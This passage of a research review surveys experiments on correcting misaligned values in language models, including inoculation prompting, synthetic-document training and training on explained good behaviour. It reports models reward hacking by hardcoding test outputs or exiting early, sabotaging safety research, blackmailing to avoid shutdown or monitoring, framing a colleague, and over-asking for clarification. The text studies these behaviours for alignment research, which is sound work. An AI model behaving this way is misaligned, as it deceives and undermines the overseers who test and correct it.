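This is the best evidence that a correction can reach a very wide range of behaviour without anyone listing the consequences. But a developer shouldn't expect correcting one misaligned belief to be as easy. GPT-4o had behaved well until shortly before the experiment, so the extra training only had to bring back an older and better-established character. Deeb and Roger's unlearning results suggest that recent additions are easier to remove than what a model learned in pretraining, so a misaligned belief from pretraining would probably be harder to remove.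 The OpenAI team also say that their result doesn't mean light finetuning can fix every kind of misalignment.

The original bad behaviour was harder to remove than the behaviour that had spread from it. The model corrected with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the model corrected with secure code. Training a cheating model on kind and sensible answers might therefore make it pleasant without stopping it from cheating.

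Behavioural tests can also miss the early stages of misalignment. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the toxic persona feature was already clearly more active, but the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose only at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. In another experiment, a model that learned to reward hack on real coding tasks scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but the feature was more active and the model was more deceptive in other tests.

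If a persona carries the misalignment, a developer could try to block that persona during training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes two failed attempts by other researchers. One penalised the features linked to misalignment, but training had bypassed the penalty by the second pass through the data. The other penalised a direction for the unwanted trait, but the model came to represent the trait along different directions. The paper reports more success with a hard projection, which completely removes the persona directions, and the misalignment did not return in a second pass.

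### Teaching a model in advance that cheating is acceptable

*Inoculation prompting* is a simpler way to stop misbehaviour from spreading. The developer tells the model that an unwanted behaviour is acceptable during training, so that the model does not generalise from it. MacDiarmid and colleagues tried this in 2025 with reinforcement learning on coding tasks whose scoring could be exploited. Models that learned to cheat on these tasks went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. When the prompt described the cheating as acceptable, models still learned to cheat but did not develop the wider misbehaviour. The persona account offers a natural explanation, because a model can do what its instructions allow without taking on the persona of a cheat.

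The prompt works only if the developer controls the later training. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Arun Jose and Julian Stastny tested whether synthetic documents could put the same belief into the weights beforehand. They generated about 56,000 documents (roughly 200 million tokens) that presented reward hacking as a way for developers to find and fix weaknesses in their training tasks. One was a *Scientific American* article dated 2035 and titled "When We Learned to Love the Hack". They trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and an equal amount of ordinary web text.

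The model then did well on eleven tests of belief. It gave more favourable answers about reward hacking than the original model, used the belief in practical tasks, and kept it through self-criticism and debate. Jose and Stastny also showed it examples of the cheating that it would later learn. It approved of these examples more than the original model did. On average, this was true even when the original model was given one of the two inoculation prompts.

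The models then went through reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong test cases. The prompt described how to cheat, either by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected outputs into the code. By the end of the runs that Jose and Stastny compared, the models were cheating almost 100% of the time.

The misalignment score averages ten measures, and higher is worse. Eight come from Petri, an automated tool in which one model plays an auditor and uses 101 scenarios to try to draw out bad behaviour. In the ninth, the model being tested can use blackmail to stop the launch of a system that would monitor its thoughts. In the tenth, it works for a trading firm and can frame a colleague to expand its own role.

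After learning to cheat, the original model scored between 0.25 and 0.36 in five runs, and the document-trained model scored between 0.37 and 0.55 in four. If the documents had made no difference, the chance of the document-trained model getting the four highest scores would be 1 in 126. It was also worse on all ten measures. With inoculation prompts, the original model still learned to cheat but ended up about as well aligned as models that had never learned to.

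Part of the gap existed before any reinforcement learning. On the blackmail test, the documents alone raised the score from about 0 to about 0.9, which adds 0.09 to a ten-part average. Jose and Stastny aren't sure why, and note that critics have called this type of scenario unrealistic. Diluting the documents with more web text didn't help. Without the blackmail test, the scores were:

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to cheat | After training on repaired tasks |
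|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 0.265 | 0.298 | – |
| Document-trained Llama | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.334 |

Learning to cheat raised the document-trained model's score by 0.134 and the original model's by 0.033. The document-trained model's score also rose a little on repaired tasks, where it couldn't cheat, so about 0.10 of its increase seems to come from cheating, which is still three times the original model's increase. On this measure, the ordinary emergent misalignment that the documents were supposed to prevent was fairly small.

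The document-trained model also began to cheat sooner, with nearly every run doing so after 10 to 15 of the 24 training steps. Jose and Stastny don't think extra practice explains its higher score. The training method updates the model using differences in reward between several attempts at the same problem, and those differences disappear once every attempt cheats successfully.

### Why the documents backfired

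Jose and Stastny ran a second experiment to test whether documents could affect later learning at all. They wrote about 19,000 documents claiming that AI systems that reward hack also tend to be consequentialists, meaning they judge actions by their consequences. Teaching the original Llama to reward hack barely changed its answers to moral questions. But when they trained it on the documents first and then taught it to reward hack, it gave consequentialist reasons significantly more often. The documents alone did not have this effect, so the link they created between the two traits showed in the model's answers only after later training taught it to reward hack.

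Jose and Stastny conclude that, at this scale, document training can create a new association but does not easily override an old one. The model presumably learned during pretraining, over hundreds of billions of tokens or more, that cheating goes with other bad behaviour, and 200 million tokens are few by comparison. They suspect that the documents even strengthened the old link. This would fit Zhang, Li and Wu's finding that models often learn which words go together without learning how they relate, since a document arguing that reward hacking is *not* a sign of misalignment still mentions the two together.

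The distinction between new and old associations is a simplification, as the researchers acknowledge. The documents about reward hacking also tried to create a new association, between cheating and being helpful. The two sets of documents differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause of the different results.

Another possible reason is that the documents endorsed slightly different behaviour from what the model later did. The *Scientific American* article praises systems that find loopholes and tell people about them, and says that staying silent is less useful. During reinforcement learning, the model exploited the loopholes and told nobody, so a model that believed the article could reasonably conclude that it was behaving badly. One of the inoculation prompts, by contrast, asked the model to cheat in that very training run and called this aligned behaviour. The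 mismatch probably isn't the whole explanation, because the document-trained model approved of the silent cheating when it saw examples. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents about the specific hacks might have worked better, which would be fairly easy to test.

*Shallow Beliefs* used one model and one set of tasks, and trained with LoRA rather than full finetuning. Its corpus was larger than earlier work suggests is necessary to implant a belief, but probably small compared with what AI companies use to teach their models values. Inoculation prompting isn't completely reliable. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from it in the models they tested. In *Shallow Beliefs*, one of the two prompts worked unreliably on the document-trained model, even though that prompt agreed with the documents.

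This result is worrying for anyone who corrects a model's value and then checks it with questions. The model passed tests of debate, self-criticism and practical use, but its new belief still didn't have its intended effect. A developer should therefore train a copy of the corrected model further on something that puts pressure on the belief, and see how its other behaviour changes.

### Documents about how an AI should behave

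Other researchers have had more success with documents, mostly by describing a whole character. In 2026, Chloe Li and colleagues used *midtraining*, which is training on selected material between pretraining and the later stages that produce a chatbot. They called their method model spec midtraining, after the "model specs" in which companies describe how their models should behave. According to *Shallow Beliefs*, their documents linked unrelated traits, such as a taste for certain cheeses and pro-American values. Training the model in one trait then brought out the other. The method succeeded in steering what the model learned later, but the links were new, so the result doesn't contradict Jose and Stastny.

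Anthropic uses documents to teach Claude its constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes in detail the values and behaviour Anthropic intends Claude to have, and is the company's final authority on them. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably. In a scenario where the model could avoid a shutdown by blackmailing someone, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary situations such as a difficult conversation.

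Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail because their safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. In their view, a model in an unfamiliar situation treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and did what AIs in such stories usually do. A scenario about sabotaging research provides some support, since Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. If this diagnosis is right, training had to correct an expectation about how AIs behave, which is close to a factual belief, and that may be why documents worked.

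Models that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less, so they had learned more than the words. But they still answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. Even Claude Opus 4.5, a later production model, did this. A developer who teaches a model that "Claude never cheats" should therefore check that the model applies the claim to itself.

The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. This seems to conflict with *Shallow Beliefs*, but Kutasov and colleagues used tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour, which pushed the model in the same direction as the documents, while Jose and Stastny rewarded cheating. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack in tasks that encourage it.

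OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports the clearest negative result. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs choosing the aligned action, a second copy on the same number about AIs choosing the misaligned action, and a third on neither. All three then received training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training, which could have confounded the comparison.

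| Type of test | Aligned compared with misaligned documents | Either set compared with no documents |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions similar to the documents | Aligned documents better | Aligned documents better, misaligned documents worse |
| Seven chat tests | Similar on five, one win each on the other two | As good or better |
| Agentic tasks, such as impossible coding problems | No significant difference on average | No significant difference on average |

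So the documents affected answers to questions much like those in the documents, and the difference between good and bad examples shrank as the tests became more realistic. On one chat test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on documents about misbehaving AIs did better than the one trained on documents about good ones. OpenAI suggests that both sets may have made the topic of alignment more prominent in the model. Testing whether documents corrected a model's values therefore also requires training on documents with the opposite message. If those help just as much, the improvement probably didn't come from the model believing the documents.

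It isn't clear why training on documents worked so much better for Anthropic than for OpenAI. Anthropic's documents included material about Claude and explained Claude's values at length, while OpenAI's were invented scenarios about AIs in general. OpenAI's model also had a lot of reasoning training afterwards, which may have erased the effect. No experiment has separated these explanations. OpenAI calls its results preliminary and says that 340 million tokens of such documents may not have been enough.

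Khursheed and colleagues (2026) studied "helpful-only" training, which teaches a model to comply with every request and can make it misaligned in other ways. According to *Shallow Beliefs*, they also found no improvement from adding documents to chat training on a constitution, and the models trained on the documents showed more conditional misalignment, meaning misbehaviour that appears only under certain conditions.

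Google DeepMind's interpretability team had mixed results when it trained Gemini 3 Flash on generated Reddit threads, emails and research papers about a Gemini with positive traits that the team had listed. The team needed many weeks to get any benefit from these documents, and early attempts often damaged the model's abilities. Starting from a model that had not yet had its chat training seemed to help. Models from the early attempts could list the right values when asked, but didn't reliably act on them in conversation. Apollo Research had the same problem with factual claims, so it isn't limited to values.

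### Demonstrating good behaviour and explaining it

If the problem is a disposition, the obvious correction is to train the model on examples of better behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues tried this first, generating about 10,000 conversations in which an AI could do something unethical to reach its goal and keeping only those in which it declined. The situations closely resembled the three used for testing, which covered blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, but training Claude Sonnet 4 on these examples reduced its misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%.

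They then generated new answers to the same kind of scenario, with extra instructions that made the model more likely to discuss its ethical obligations. They removed the instructions before training. The AI still declined in every example, but now it usually explained why.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the three scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| The AI declines | 30 million | 15% |
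| The AI declines and reasons about its values | 29 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| The AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice data is the most interesting for a developer who has one belief to correct. In these conversations, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the AI gave careful advice. The AI never faced that choice itself and had no tools to misuse, so the improvement had to carry over from the advice the model gave to its own actions, a kind of spread that factual corrections often lack.

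The effect depended on the quality of the explanations and didn't come just from discussing dilemmas. In the last step of producing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped that step, misbehaviour rose to 19%, nearly as high as with no training.

Training on the specific failure also left other failures in place. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the test, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. Yet in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with a different approach. The blackmail rate alone would therefore have been misleading. Kutasov and colleagues still think direct training is sensible for a narrow fault, such as weakness to one trick.

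Google DeepMind's team trained a model on similar advice conversations and found that this helped on all four of its tests, by amounts ranging from mild to significant. In one test, the model played a therapist and a second model played a client who tried to get it to endorse a delusion. In another, an auditor spent five turns trying to make the model violate a given trait. The tests involved tools or long conversations, neither of which appeared in the training data.

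Values, like facts, can spread too far. In an early version, the Gemini team wanted the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Every training example was reasonable, but so many contained a clarifying question that the model began asking for clarification about everything, including "What is 1+1?". The team's explanation is that a model can do well in training by always showing a trait if almost every example calls for it. Mixing in ordinary conversations helped with the general problem. A developer who trains a model not to cheat should likewise include plenty of coding tasks where cheating never comes up, or the model may start treating every test as suspicious.

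Reinforcement learning can also produce broad improvements. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models on realistic scenarios that called for beneficial traits. Scores improved on dozens of benchmarks, including some outside the training subjects, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. Training can also target narrower problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, AI agents devised training methods that significantly reduced ten known problems, such as deception and sycophancy, while mostly preserving the models' general abilities.

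But such corrections are still not dependable. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This assessment comes from Anthropic itself, nearly seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, so it carries some weight against the company's more encouraging results.

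Most of the successes also involved changing many values or habits together. None of these experiments replaced a single evaluative belief that a model already held with a better one, and then checked both that the model's other values stayed the same and that the change survived training that rewarded the old belief. An example would be correcting a model's belief that cheating on tests is acceptable, then training it in a setting that rewards cheating. *Shallow Beliefs* came closest, but it tried to make a model more tolerant of cheating. Teaching a model to disapprove of cheating might be easier, because the new belief would agree with the association the model learned in pretraining.
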